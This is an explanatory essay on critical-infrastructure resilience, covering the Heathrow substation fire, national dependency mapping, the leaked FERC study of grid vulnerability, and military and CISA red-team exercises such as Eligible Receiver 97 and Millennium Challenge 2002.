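Heathrow's three supply points each serve different parts of the airport, and any two can meet its peak demand. Heathrow normally keeps them separate because, if they were connected, a fault on the public network could drive damaging amounts of power through the airport's cables. Engineers have to reconfigure the airport's network by hand to move a terminal from one supply to another, and Heathrow's plan allowed 10 to 12 hours for this.

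The supply from North Hyde fed some of the terminals and several systems that the whole airport relied on. Generators kept the runways and essential safety systems going, so aircraft could still land, but Heathrow could not operate normally. Its engineers began switching at 2 a.m. They restored power to every terminal by 10:56 a.m. and to the rest of the network by 2:23 p.m., roughly as planned. Staff then had to check the safety systems before letting passengers in.

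Heathrow's board asked Ruth Kelly, a former transport secretary, to investigate. In Heathrow's *Kelly Review published* (2025), she concluded that different choices on the day "would not have materially changed the outcome". Although the airport commissioned her review, NESO's timings support her conclusion, because there was no quick way to switch supplies after North Hyde failed.

Heathrow had made the important decisions about its power supply years before the outage. The Kelly Review, quoted in Travel Weekly's *Analysis Heathrow vindicated over shutdown for now*, found that people at Heathrow knew the loss of one supply would suspend operations "for a significant period" and rated this as high-impact but unlikely. They had considered adding a ring of high-voltage cable to make the network more flexible, but NESO found that they had not fully explored the idea or carried it out. NESO also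 saw no evidence that Heathrow had rehearsed the sudden loss of one supply. COVID-19 had delayed some major upgrades, but Kelly's team concluded that the upgrades would not have prevented the closure, according to Airport Industry-News' *Kelly Review published investigating Heathrow's closure*.

Heathrow had some reason to rely on the grid. The national transmission network was 99.99993 percent reliable in 2023–24, and no transformer of this kind had caught fire in service since 2013. But Heathrow expected an "uninterruptable" supply at each point, with few exceptions, and nobody had promised this. The engineering standards require network companies to have spare equipment but do not guarantee that any particular supply point will stay on.

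### Who knew, and what a map would have shown

National Grid, SSEN and NESO knew that North Hyde supplied Heathrow, but they told the review they had not known what losing North Hyde could do to the airport. Heathrow knew the consequences, but National Grid held evidence that a failure was more likely than Heathrow assumed. NESO knew of no regulation requiring the network companies to ask how the airport's wiring worked. The Kelly Review found a similar gap inside Heathrow, where people outside the technical team knew less about how long an outage could last.

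Secrecy made such gaps harder to close. The government designates some sites as critical national infrastructure but does not tell network companies which of their customers are on the list. Hiding the list from attackers is reasonable, but it also meant that the engineers who decided which transformer to service first had no official way of knowing which critical sites depended on it.

A map that recorded only connections would have made Heathrow look very safe. In Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 2nd July 2025* (2025), a minister tells the Commons that it is "rare for any site to have such a resilient connection". That description fits the three supplies, but it is misleading about the airport because it leaves out the 10 to 12 hours that switching takes. This recovery time was probably the most useful fact to put on a map, and Heathrow already had it in its plans. A detailed map of the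 substation would also have shown the two old transformers side by side without a fire wall, and the circuit that the standby would share.

The moisture and the broken suppression system belong in maintenance records rather than a map of connections, because the condition of equipment changes too often to map. A map could still have helped National Grid decide which overdue work was most urgent. When the company postponed the 2021 maintenance in favor of riskier jobs, it did not know that a failure at North Hyde could close Heathrow. But it did not need a map to know that the bushing should be replaced, since its own guidance already called for that. Searching its records for serious readings with no logged repair would probably have been enough to find the problem.

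A good dependency map would have done more to prevent the airport's closure than to prevent the fire, and only if somebody had acted on it. Heathrow's record of acting on such information is discouraging.

### Repairs since the fire

NESO made 12 recommendations, including that energy companies follow up recorded faults and assess the combined risks at each site. It also wanted critical sites with several power supplies to consider how quickly they could switch between them. The government's response, *NESO's North Hyde report* (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, 2025), set out 20 actions. Unlike the 12 actions from Exercise Alice, each had an owner and a deadline, none later than autumn 2026.

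Many of the 20 only commit someone to "review" or "consider" a change. For dependency mapping, NESO and the department had until spring 2026 to "scope options" for streamlining the work already under way. The department also agreed to consider whether the law should let network companies treat critical customers differently, which their licenses generally forbid. It promised an Energy Resilience Strategy during 2026, and *Britain cannot afford a postcode lottery in energy resilience* (Rhodes, 2026) still described the strategy as "forthcoming" in August.

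There is more public evidence about maintenance. DNV, an independent auditor, inspected a selection of National Grid's substations and reported in December 2025. In *Independent Asset Audit on critical National Grid Electricity Transmission (NGET) substation assets* (2026), Ofgem welcomed the auditor's view that the company generally followed good practice. But it asked National Grid to follow up postponed maintenance more firmly and improve its compliance with oil testing for bushings, almost a year after a fire that probably began in a bushing whose oil had tested badly. National Grid (2026) replied two days later that it had already clarified its guidance on bushings. It set deadlines of the end of April to fix its handling of postponed work and 31 December to compare its maintenance targets with the rest of the industry's.

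Ofgem is also investigating whether National Grid broke the law or the terms of its license. It announced the investigation on the day NESO's report came out (Ofgem, 2025), and the case was still open in March 2026 (Ofgem, *Investigation into National Grid Electricity Transmission plc and its compliance with obligations*).

After the fire, National Grid began re-testing the resilience of substations that serve strategic infrastructure and studying how well its most important customers could cope with a failure. That study is, in effect, a small dependency map. National Grid also planned to install the replacement transformer well away from the other two. Heathrow promised to carry out all of Kelly's recommendations, and ministers have said that the wiring inside the airport is Heathrow's responsibility.

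### National maps

The British government has been trying to make such a map for the whole country. In 2020 it expanded its work on critical infrastructure to gather data on the links between sectors. The Cabinet Office and two security agencies have since built the CNI Knowledge Base, a tool that covers 13 sectors, from water and energy to finance and food. Each sector's government department lists the essential functions, the equipment and systems each one needs, and what would happen if one of them failed. The departments all record their data in the same way, so analysts should be able to trace a failure from one sector into another.

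That last step was unfinished when NESO examined the program in 2025, and the Cabinet Office could not give a completion date. The work depended on every department contributing and on operators volunteering a lot of information. The Cabinet Office conceded that progress needed to be faster. In November 2025, DESNZ was still working with other departments to map how critical sites depend on energy.

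The United States has had similar trouble. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of the country's most important infrastructure and relies on states to nominate sites. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed this work in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022). It found that no more than 14 of 56 states and territories updated their entries in any year from 2017 to 2021. Nine of the 12 CISA officials and all ten of the outside stakeholders it interviewed about the list doubted its relevance and usefulness.

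In 2019 the agency had started over, this time with 55 "national critical functions" such as supplying water and generating electricity. It planned to break each function into parts and trace what those parts depend on. This approach suits a connected economy better than a list of important buildings, but the auditors found that most of the people they interviewed had taken little part in the work, had not heard of it or did not understand its goals.

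Private companies own much of the infrastructure in both countries, and they have reasons not to disclose its weak points. Doing so may give a regulator grounds for a fine or help a competitor. Companies also have to pay engineers to collect the data, while much of the benefit goes to others. Governments could compel companies to answer, but an official who doesn't know how an airport's wiring works may not know which questions to ask. In 2002, Congress tried to reassure companies by exempting the infrastructure information they volunteer from public-records requests. But the exemption doesn't prevent leaks, and a finished map would be as useful to saboteurs as to planners.

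## The leaked study of the US power grid

In 2013 staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the reliability of the American transmission grid, made a map of this kind by identifying the substations whose loss would harm the country most. The study leaked, and in March 2014 the Wall Street Journal reported its most alarming result. By November FERC had made physical security compulsory at the most important substations, though the dates don't support crediting the leak for this reform.

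### A study meant for sharing

The fullest account is the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015). In February or March 2013, FERC's chairman, Jon Wellinghoff, told his staff to identify critical substations and simulate what would happen if they failed. He later said he wanted to check two earlier reports, from 1981 and 2012, which had found the government poorly prepared for a major attack on the grid. The staff used software that calculates how power would flow through the rest of the network after a substation failed. After they briefed him in March, he asked for scenarios in which the whole grid would collapse, and received them by mid-April.

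That same month, someone shot at the transformers of a major substation in Metcalf, California. The utility that owned it, PG&E, lost the use of the substation, but its customers kept their power. The study was already under way, though the attack must have made its results look more urgent.

From June to October 2013, Wellinghoff and his staff presented the results to utilities, federal officials and congressional staff. He wanted substation owners to protect their substations better. The people who built the simulations were uneasy about sharing the results, and one senior official warned in writing that an attacker could use the work as "a very nice road map". In April, an official had asked Wellinghoff to show generic examples instead of the real results, but he refused. FERC collected 106 signed nondisclosure agreements, nearly all from industry, while some federal officials and congressional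 staff saw the material without signing anything.

### What the Journal printed

On 12 March 2014, the Wall Street Journal reported that saboteurs could cause a coast-to-coast blackout by disabling nine of the country's 55,000 transmission substations on a hot summer day (*U.S. Risks National Blackout From Small-Scale Attack*, excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission considered 30 substations critical, but the Journal told readers that it "isn't publishing the list", according to KTOO's *Small-Scale Attacks Could Bring Down U.S. Power Grid* (2014).

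FERC's acting chair, Cheryl LaFleur, credited the Journal for withholding the names but said that printing the rest "crosses the line from transparency to irresponsibility" (Courthouse News, *FERC Blasts WSJ for Reporting Blackout Risk*). Murkowski (2014) objected in a Senate speech, *Grid Security*, that the article had described the regions involved and the number of substations. She and Mary Landrieu, who led the Senate energy committee, asked the Department of Energy's Inspector General to find out how the leak had happened.

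### The inquiry

The Inspector General found FERC's controls "severely lacking". Staff had labeled the documents inconsistently, and someone had taken a laptop and a portable device containing parts of the analysis out of the building without authorization. FERC had introduced rules for critical energy infrastructure information in 2003, but it wrote them to protect documents that utilities submitted. They included no instruction for staff to consider whether their own work might need to be classified for national security reasons. Officials raised that question at least four times between July 2013 and April 2014, but FERC did not request a formal decision until July 2014.

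Wellinghoff denied releasing specific information but acknowledged discussing the weaknesses in general terms with at least one journalist. He also said nobody had told him the material might be classified. The Inspector General could not fully reconcile Wellinghoff's version of events with that of his staff, partly because Wellinghoff's FERC email account held no messages from a relevant period in October and November 2013. Investigators recovered some of his emails from colleagues' accounts. The published report does not identify the Journal's source.

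Officials also changed their minds about how secret the study should have been. In April 2014 the Inspector General, relying on two experts at the Department of Energy, warned that FERC should have kept it secret as a national security matter (AP, *Gov't says report on power grid threats mishandled*, 2014). In August the department ruled that the study was unclassified, and the same two experts agreed after seeing more information from FERC. The Department of Homeland Security would have called it sensitive but unclassified.

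Several officials had a practical reason not to classify the study. If it had been classified, they could not have shown it to most of the utilities that needed to act on it. The Inspector General replied that the government could have given some utility staff security clearances. This would have helped, but clearances take time, and too much secrecy also causes problems. Britain's network companies, for example, had no official way of knowing which of their customers were critical.

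### Reforms before and after the leak

Most of the important steps came before the Journal's article. The dates below come mainly from *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid*, a 2015 report by the Congressional Research Service, which researches policy for Congress. NERC is the nonprofit that writes and enforces the grid's reliability standards under FERC's supervision.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
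| February or March 2013 | Wellinghoff orders the study |
| April 2013 | The Metcalf attack |
| June to October 2013 | FERC presents the study to utilities and officials |
| October 2013 | NERC revises its voluntary security guidance |
| Late 2013 | Federal agencies begin briefing utilities and police on Metcalf |
| February 2014 | Newspapers cover Metcalf; two large utilities announce security spending |
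| 7 March 2014 | FERC orders NERC to write a compulsory standard within 90 days |
| 12 March 2014 | The Journal reports the study's main result |
| 23 May 2014 | NERC proposes the standard |
| 20 November 2014 | FERC approves it with minor changes |
| 4 December 2015 | A new law protects information about the grid |

FERC ordered the standard five days before the article appeared, so the article can't have prompted the order. It doesn't seem to have changed the schedule either, since NERC had a 90-day deadline from the start and finished 13 days early.

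The publicity in February is a more likely cause of FERC's order. Wellinghoff, who had left office, gave interviews about Metcalf, and some of the coverage also mentioned FERC's analysis. *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Physical Security at Critical Facilities* (Art and Gutherz, 2014) reports that four senators then pressed for action. FERC had relied on briefings and voluntary guidance for most of the previous year, but it issued its order within weeks. NERC's chief executive had opposed a compulsory standard as too inflexible, and public attention to the attack probably helped to overcome that resistance.

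Some utilities acted before the publicity. Dominion started to improve security at its substations in 2013, and in February 2014 it announced that it would spend up to $500 million over five to seven years on protection and spare equipment. The attack itself, or the private briefings, may have been enough to persuade it. PG&E announced that it would spend about $100 million over three years. In August 2014, thieves broke into the Metcalf substation and stole construction equipment, and PG&E admitted that its staff had not responded properly to the alarms.

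The standard requires owners to identify their critical substations, have an outsider check the list, assess the threats, and write and carry out a security plan. Owners assess each substation separately. Critics complained that this ignored simultaneous attacks on several substations, which were the whole subject of FERC's study. FERC answered that protecting individually critical substations would also protect against simultaneous attacks, and that it might widen the standard later. So the leaked study seems to have had little influence even on the content of the rule.

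By February 2018, NERC had audited about 45 percent of the companies with critical substations and found no major failures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security*. The Service judged that the grid was probably safer than five years before, but not necessarily as safe as the industry's own risk assessments called for. Outsiders can't easily check, because NERC keeps the detailed results confidential. NERC's physical security standard also leaves out local distribution substations, which fall under state regulators. The Congressional Research Service (2023) raised this gap after attackers disabled several local substations with little physical security.

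### Whether the article raised the danger

Murkowski argued that the leak had potentially put lives at risk. The article was what Bostrom would call an idea hazard, because it gave adversaries the idea that a small number of substations might be enough but did not identify them. However, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had already published a similar warning in 1990, as had the National Research Council in 2012. The Journal added a striking number and the authority of a federal regulator, which may have drawn the attention of people who would never read a technical report.

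The later attacks that the Congressional Research Service describes were local, and none resembled the coordinated national attack in FERC's scenarios. This is only weak evidence that the article was harmless, because such an attack would be rare in any case and a failed plot might never come to light. Still, the newspaper was clearly right to withhold the list. The owners needed years to protect their substations, and a reader with the names could have acted much sooner. Printing the names would also have added little to the public argument for a standard, since people can see that the country should protect its weak substations without knowing which ones they are.

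The article had a clearer effect on secrecy. It led to the Senate's request for an inquiry, and Murkowski and Landrieu said they would consider a law against such disclosures. But here too, some of the pressure predated the article. When reporters requested the study early in 2014, FERC refused under existing exemptions to freedom of information law, and one of its lawyers said a specific exemption from Congress would be safer. According to AssurX (2014), FERC commissioner John Norris asked Congress on 7 March, before the article came out, to protect sensitive information.

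In December 2015, Congress passed a transportation law that exempted critical electric infrastructure information from freedom of information requests and told FERC to write rules on handling it. FERC (2016) banned unauthorized disclosure and set penalties for employees and certain others who knowingly break the ban. This partly fixed a problem the Inspector General had found, which was that FERC could not penalize people outside the federal service for leaking sensitive but unclassified material. The rules also make it easier for agencies and companies to share such information voluntarily, so officials have an option between classifying a study and leaving it open to public requests.

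### How accurate such studies are

The Department of Energy's classification officials doubted the study's headline result. They found that FERC's staff had assumed that power stations were running at full capability, that every safety system designed to prevent a collapse failed, and that the lost substations could not be restored. The officials concluded that even under these "highly unlikely assumptions", parts of the grid would have kept running as separate islands, so the blackout would not have been nationwide.

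This is a serious criticism, but it isn't a full technical review. The officials were deciding whether to classify the study, and they relied partly on information from FERC. FERC staff had earlier described the possible effects as devastating but now called the scenarios "hypothetical". FERC also wanted to keep sharing the results with utilities, so it had a reason to play them down. The Congressional Research Service noted that most analysts still thought severe regional blackouts were technically possible. FERC has never published its methods or results. This secrecy may have kept the study from attackers, but it also prevents independent engineers from checking it for mistakes and settling the question.

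FERC's staff had at least simulated the flow of power. Many academic studies just treat the grid as points joined by lines and measure how well connected it remains when some points are removed. This works fairly well for roads, because a driver who finds a bridge closed will usually take a nearby detour. Electricity spreads over all the available paths at once, in proportions that depend on the physics of the lines, so losing one substation can overload equipment some distance away while a neighboring line carries nothing.

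Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how much this matters. They took 40 areas of the eastern US grid and a standard test network, removed up to ten points at a time in five different ways, and compared three measures of the damage. Two measures, the average distance between points and "connectivity loss", were based only on connections. Connectivity loss is the average share of power stations that a point can no longer reach, so a town that was connected to ten power stations and can now reach only eight has a loss of 20 percent. The third measure was the size of the blackout in a simulation that followed the flow of power and switched off overloaded lines one after another.

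On average, the three measures showed similar trends, but they often gave different results for individual cases. Connectivity loss had a correlation of 0.48 with blackout size (1 would be a perfect match), so it accounted for less than a quarter of the variation. Many failures that barely affected the connections caused very large blackouts. The measures also gave different results for which kind of attack was the most dangerous, so a planner who used the wrong one could spend money protecting the wrong places.

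Hines and colleagues compared one model with another rather than with real blackouts, and their simulation simplified how a grid behaves, so its results are not conclusive. But a measure that leaves out the flow of electricity needs some independent evidence to support it, and this comparison provided little.

One of the simple models had already caused alarm in Washington. It came from a paper by Wang Jianwei, a graduate student in China, and his professor on how failures might spread through the US grid. The Benton Institute's *Academic Paper in China Sets Off Alarms in US* quotes Larry Wortzel, a military strategist, telling a House committee in March 2010 that the paper described "how to attack a small U.S. power grid sub-network" and bring down the entire US grid. Wang said he wanted to make networks safer, and that researchers in his field usually say "attack" when they simulate a failure.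 American scientists who read the paper told The New York Times that nobody could use it to take down a grid. Hines and colleagues tested the paper's main prediction in their simulation and found that it failed, although they had measured the load on each point somewhat differently.

Wortzel seems to have judged the paper by its title and subject. To judge whether a study is dangerous, it is better to check whether its method works and whether it contains details of real equipment. Hines and colleagues used real data, requested from FERC under its confidentiality rules, with the actual locations removed. They could therefore publish a useful warning to other researchers without helping anyone find a target.

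### Sean Gorman and the combining of public facts

Wellinghoff told the Inspector General that he had considered the study unclassified because it was drawn from public sources. FERC's model also contained utility data that the agency had long restricted. But even a study made entirely from public facts can be sensitive. Suppose a church newsletter lists the families going on a choir trip, a directory gives their addresses, and a photograph of a summer party shows that one of them keeps a spare key under a flowerpot. Any one of these would be of little use to a burglar, but with all three he would know which house to enter, when and how. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General said that FERC staff had not understood that combining public information can produce something sensitive or even classified.

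Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University, had run into this problem a decade earlier. His dissertation mapped American businesses and industries and the fiber-optic cables connecting them. Blumenfeld (2003) reported in the Washington Post that Gorman had compiled the map from unclassified public material on the internet. George Mason University (2003) later added that Gorman and his adviser, Laurie Schintler, had also bought data from companies.

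When the researchers showed the map to executives from large financial firms, Gorman clicked on a single cable running into an office and brought up the names of 25 telecommunications providers. A firm that paid two of those providers for backup could have lost both if a workman cut that cable. The executives were alarmed enough to suggest the researchers shouldn't leave the building with the laptop. They also decided to hold an exercise with the telecommunications industry that summer, simulating attacks on their systems.

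Some government officials wanted to classify the work. Richard Clarke, who had recently left as the White House's cyberterrorism chief, said Gorman should get his grade and then he and his professor "both should burn it". Brenton Greene of the Department of Homeland Security approved of the research and was helping the university's center look for federal funding, but he recommended against distributing the work openly. Kathleen Sullivan, the dean of Stanford Law School, said the government was using money to encourage silence that it could not constitutionally require.

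The university imposed strict rules of its own. Gorman worked in a locked room that only he and two colleagues could enter, and when their computer crashed, they froze the hard drive and smashed it. The university decided he would publish only the most general parts of his work and insisted that the Post not print his results. He worried that he would struggle to find an academic job if he couldn't discuss his research.

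Rappaport writes in *On the Map* that Gorman received his doctorate in 2004 and put the more sensitive material into a separate report. Two years later, he and two professors founded a mapping company whose main clients included the Department of Homeland Security. The separate report was a good compromise because officials and some of the affected firms saw the details, while other researchers could still learn from the general findings. Its main weakness was that a company that wasn't shown the details might never have learned that its backup connection ran through the same cable as its main one.

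Michael Vatis, a former head of the government's infrastructure protection center, told Blumenfeld that the gap between exposing a weakness and repairing it was dangerous, but he doubted that obscurity would work. AI gives more reason for doubt. Scattered facts used to be fairly safe because collecting them took a determined person months or years, but an AI agent can do much of that work cheaply. An agent would have more trouble with unpublished facts, such as the detailed engineering data behind a realistic grid simulation. Restricting that data probably still slows an attacker down, but hiding the location of a substation visible from the road achieves very little.

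## Red-team exercises: Eligible Receiver 97 and its successors

FERC's staff attacked the power grid only in a computer model, which left experts arguing about whether the real grid would have collapsed. A red team can settle such an argument by attacking the real system. In June 1997, hackers from the US National Security Agency (NSA) did this to the Department of Defense. They broke into many of its computers using tools that anyone could find on the internet, and the defenders discovered that none of them was in charge of the defense.

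### How an exercise is set up

Suppose the director of a hospital wants to know whether a stranger could reach its morphine. She hires two people to try and gives them a signed letter of authorization, without which they would be breaking the law. Their objective is to leave a sticker on the morphine cabinet. Under the rules of engagement, they may lie to staff and pick locks, but they may not enter a ward, touch a patient or take any drugs. The director and her head of security, the only staff who know about the plan, form the control group, which can stop the exercise if a patient collapses in the corridor or a guard calls the police.

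The pair reach the cabinet on their second evening. They report which doors they used, who saw them, and where somebody could have stopped them. The director gives each repair an owner and a deadline, and a few months later she sends a different pair to try again.

Instead of a live test, a hospital director could hold a discussion exercise, as British health officials did with Exercise Alice. She could ask her staff what the night porter would do if a stranger in scrubs walked past. The porter would probably say that he'd ask for identification, and he might believe it. Such discussions are cheap and safe, and they are good at revealing when two departments each think the other is responsible. But without a live adversary, people can only describe how they expect the defenses to work.

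Military planners call the defenders the blue team and the control group the white cell. Their red teams also need a letter of authorization. FAS, a nonprofit that follows government secrecy, quotes a 2011 Army regulation that authorizes certified teams to enter military networks from outside, as a real enemy would.

A red team needs only one way in, so it will usually miss others. If it fails, the defenses may be good, but the team may also have been weak or short of time, or the rules may have kept it away from the weak spot. For example, the hospital's pair would not find a door that opens only from a ward.

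### The attack of June 1997

Eligible Receiver was a series of exercises in which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff tested how the military would handle a crisis. According to *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a declassified Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing, the 1997 exercise ran from 9 to 13 June and was the first large one about an attack on computer networks. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) adds to this account for the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains and publishes government papers. The National Security Agency's team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to change US policies toward those countries. A blue team drawn from several agencies advised the people responding to the attack.

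Richard Marshall, then a senior lawyer at the NSA, described the legal preparations in Security Magazine's *Four Days in June*. He had to persuade NSA and Defense Department lawyers, and later Attorney General Janet Reno, that the exercise would not break any laws, expose weaknesses to the public or bring down the internet. The red team could use only software already available online, not the NSA's secret tools. Marshall's preparations looked so suspicious that the agency's security staff questioned him as a possible spy.

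Much of the attack was imaginary, including the attacks on electricity and emergency phone lines in eight cities, which the organizers based on weaknesses they believed the real systems had. Nobody tried to black out an American city, so the exercise is poor evidence that hackers could have done so in 1997. The exercise also had a physical side, which the public learned about only when Martelle's documents came out. Role-players hijacked a ship at sea, and the scenario included attacks on satellite tracking stations in Guam and Hawaii, with four civilian hostages.

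The intrusions into the Defense Department's own networks were real. The team's priority targets included the National Military Command Center, where officers monitor crises for the country's leaders, and several of the regional and specialist commands that run military operations. According to the Joint Chiefs' briefing, the attacks included removing and changing data, interrupting email and disrupting phone service. Security Magazine reported that the team gained complete control of more than 35 government networks, but gave no source for the number. It also reported that the exercise uncovered foreign spies who were already inside. William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director at the time, told the magazine that most people reacted to this news with disbelief.

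Keith Abernethy, who chose the red team's targets, said that the defenders were on the run by the third day and that his side had done only about 30 percent of what it could have. He may have exaggerated out of pride in his team. But a hostile state would not have limited itself to free software or worried about American law, so the real danger was probably greater than the exercise showed.

According to the briefing, poor security habits caused some of the weaknesses, and many administrators must have known about those habits without thinking them serious. The organizational failures were more surprising. Nobody had the job of coordinating the department's defense, its staff had little ability to detect an attack, and leaders could not make decisions fast enough to keep up with one. Inspecting the same computers one by one would have revealed the bad passwords, but not that nobody was coordinating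 their defense.

Lawyers and officers also disagreed about how to tell crime from war. Major General Byron, in an *Observation Report* on the exercise, wrote that it was hard to distinguish a series of criminal acts from a concerted attack on the country. The distinction mattered because it determined whether the police or the military would respond.

The Department of Defense still withholds in full 13 of the 26 pages of *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, the slides that summarize the exercise. Captain Michael Sare, who led the red team, had to use freedom of information law to get papers about his own exercise released, and was surprised that so much remained classified after 20 years. The public still doesn't know exactly which flaws his team used or how many were fixed. The military has presumably scrapped most of the computers involved, so keeping individual flaws secret can't protect much, though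 some of the methods may still be sensitive.

### Repairs, and two teenagers

The first repairs began quickly. According to the Defense Department's slides, the NSA gave about 80 percent of its list of vulnerabilities to the Defense Information Systems Agency, which ran the department's shared networks, and expected to hand over the rest by 1 August. Between 23 June and 3 July, specialists were due to brief and help staff on site at the commands the red team had attacked. The Joint Staff also planned to test the fixes in later exercises. Britain's health department had no comparable follow-up after Exercise Alice.

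A real attack tested the repairs first. From 1 to 26 February 1998, in an incident the military called Solar Sunrise, intruders broke into Defense Department computers at bases around the country and collected many passwords. American forces were preparing for possible operations in the Persian Gulf, and officials feared that a foreign enemy was getting ready for something worse. The FBI then searched the homes of the attackers, two 16-year-old boys in California. An older hacker in Israel may have coached them. The boys had used moderately sophisticated tools and a well-known flaw in a common operating system.

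The Joint Chiefs concluded that Solar Sunrise had confirmed the findings of Eligible Receiver. The department still had no effective warning system, too few ways to detect intruders and no quick way to identify them. General Byron's question about crime and war had also arisen in a real attack, since the intrusions by two schoolboys had looked like the work of a foreign military for most of a month. The boys' success shows that eight months had not been enough to fix the department's organizational problems. It doesn't prove that the specific flaws on the NSA's list remained unfixed, because the boys may have used a different one.

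The larger reform came in August, when the Joint Chiefs decided to create a task force with authority over the whole department's network defense, according to a 1998 background paper by Healey, then an Air Force captain. The paper said the two events had shown the lack of central control. The department set up the task force in December 1998, and it reached full strength the following June, according to the National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense* (2019). After several mergers and name changes, it became part of U.S. Cyber Command, which has ranked alongside the military's other top commands since 2018.

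Martelle writes that Eligible Receiver led directly to Cyber Command. Major General John Campbell, the task force's first commander, also gave the exercise much of the credit, but he told Route Fifty, in *DOD set to fight hackers both foreign and domestic* (1999), that Solar Sunrise, the intrusion by teenagers, had reinforced the lesson. The dates suggest that the intrusion deserves more credit than Martelle gives it. After the exercise, officials sent out lists and held briefings, but the Joint Chiefs put somebody in charge only after the intrusion. Without the exercise, though, they might have treated the intrusion as a matter for the police.

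Even then, the repairs were incomplete. Marshall said officials had acted on some of the lessons and postponed others for reasons of policy and money. Papers that the National Security Archive published in *New documents demonstrate the multi-agency impact of Eligible Receiver 97-1 (ER97-1)* (2021) suggest that the department was also hampered by losing technical staff while it had more and more networks to defend.

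### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002 the American military held Millennium Challenge, a far more expensive exercise, and learned less from it than it could have. It cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people, some maneuvering with real ships and aircraft and others fighting in linked computer simulations. Joint Forces Command, which developed new ways for the services to fight together, wanted to test its ideas for using superior information to defeat a regional power quickly. Its commander, General Buck Kernan, said beforehand that the exercise would be "free play" and that the red team could win.

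*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) gives the most balanced account, based on interviews with most of the senior people involved. Kernan chose Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, to lead the red team because he was devious. Van Riper received an ultimatum that his side could not accept, concluded that the Americans were about to attack, and struck first with missiles and boats loaded with explosives. Within about ten minutes he had sunk 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier.

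Kernan told the white cell to refloat the ships because real paratroopers and Marines were waiting to practice a landing, which they couldn't do without a fleet. From then on, the controllers barred the red team from firing on certain aircraft and made it place its air defenses where the blue team could destroy them. Six days into the exercise, Van Riper gave up command and stayed on as an adviser.

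Van Riper (2002) gave a more detailed account in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, judging how much each restriction had damaged the test. He thought some had mattered little, such as the absence of independent reporters in the simulated news, but others were serious. His forces could not start any significant attack at night. Controllers barred him from using chemical weapons, although the enemy he was playing had them and was supposed to be willing to use them. When the blue team could not gather enough strength to take four islands, the controllers had the defenders of two of them surrender. The blue team also fired 67 more missiles of one planned type than the Navy would have owned, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early.

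Van Riper concluded that the controllers had been scripting a blue victory since at least 31 July. He wrote that Joint Forces Command could honestly describe the event only as training and that any other description was "not credible".

Kernan answered Van Riper at a press conference, which the Department of Defense transcribed in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said that Van Riper had treated an experiment as an ordinary exercise. The command was testing many ideas at once and had the transport planes for only 36 hours. In a war, commanders would have waited for chemicals to clear or landed somewhere else, but in the experiment the planes had to return to real operations and there were few other places to land. He regretted using the words "free play" but denied that anyone had decided the results in advance.

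He also argued convincingly that the red team sank the fleet partly because of the way the simulation worked. The real ships had to stay in narrow training lanes near the coast, and the software moved their simulated counterparts to the same positions. This suddenly put the fleet within sight of the enemy's shore, where the Navy said it would never have gone. The controllers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated automatic defenses, which kept shooting at civilian traffic.

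According to Van Riper's report, the controllers found that the simulated ships could not shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. A retired naval officer then recalculated the losses without those missiles and found that the fleet would have lost only one fewer ship. But he did not move the fleet back out to sea, so nobody knows how many ships would have survived in a sensible position.

Kernan was entitled to refloat the fleet so that the exercise could continue, but results obtained after that should not be reported as proof that the command's concepts worked. Joint Forces Command came close to reporting them that way. According to Zenko, its officials and Pentagon officials told the press that the exercise had validated all 11 major concepts. Kernan was more careful, and said that only two of the four main ideas were ready to go forward. The command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final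 Report* praised the exercise as its "most extensive and realistic assessment" so far. But Zenko found that, deep in the same 752-page report, the command admitted it had constrained the red team until "the end state was scripted", so Van Riper was right on the main point.

The Defense Department kept that report from the public for years, and Van Riper's report for much longer. A researcher requested Van Riper's report in 2013, and the department released part of it eleven years later, after a review by five agencies, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024). Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, who had commanded the sunken fleet, called the experience a watershed and later set up at least 20 red teams of his own.

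*World Naval Developments* (U.S. Naval Institute, 2002) describes an earlier case of umpires reversing a fleet's losses. Japanese officers rehearsed the Battle of Midway in 1942 and lost several carriers in the game. The umpires canceled the sinkings because they didn't want to offend their superiors, and the Americans then sank the carriers in the real battle.

Both American exercises restricted the attackers. The NSA's team won despite its restrictions, which made its victory more convincing. Because the restrictions on Van Riper's team caused its defeat, the result proved very little about the defenders.

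### What repeated tests find

Regulators and security agencies now run so many red-team exercises that they can look for patterns. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, publishes anonymized accounts of some of its own. In 2022 its team spent months inside the network of a large infrastructure operator that had a mature security program. The operator's staff never noticed, even when the team tried to set off alarms. An extra login check kept the team out of one sensitive system.

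CISA's reports also show how slowly organizations repair what a test finds. During a 2023 exercise at a federal agency, the red team got in through a server with a known flaw and promptly told its contacts there, but the agency took more than two weeks to install an available fix. At an infrastructure operator described in a November 2024 report, leaders had misjudged how likely and damaging an attack would be, so they put off dealing with a vulnerability that their own security staff had identified. CISA's team first entered that operator's network through a back door that earlier security testers had forgotten to remove.

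The agency also tracks which attack methods succeed across its wider program of assessments, most of which are simpler than a full red-team exercise. In fiscal year 2022, it and the Coast Guard carried out 121 assessments, and misuse of genuine accounts made up 54 percent of the successful attacks. The next year they carried out 143, and the share fell to 41 percent. The two groups of organizations were different, so the drop may just reflect who asked for a test rather than any progress.

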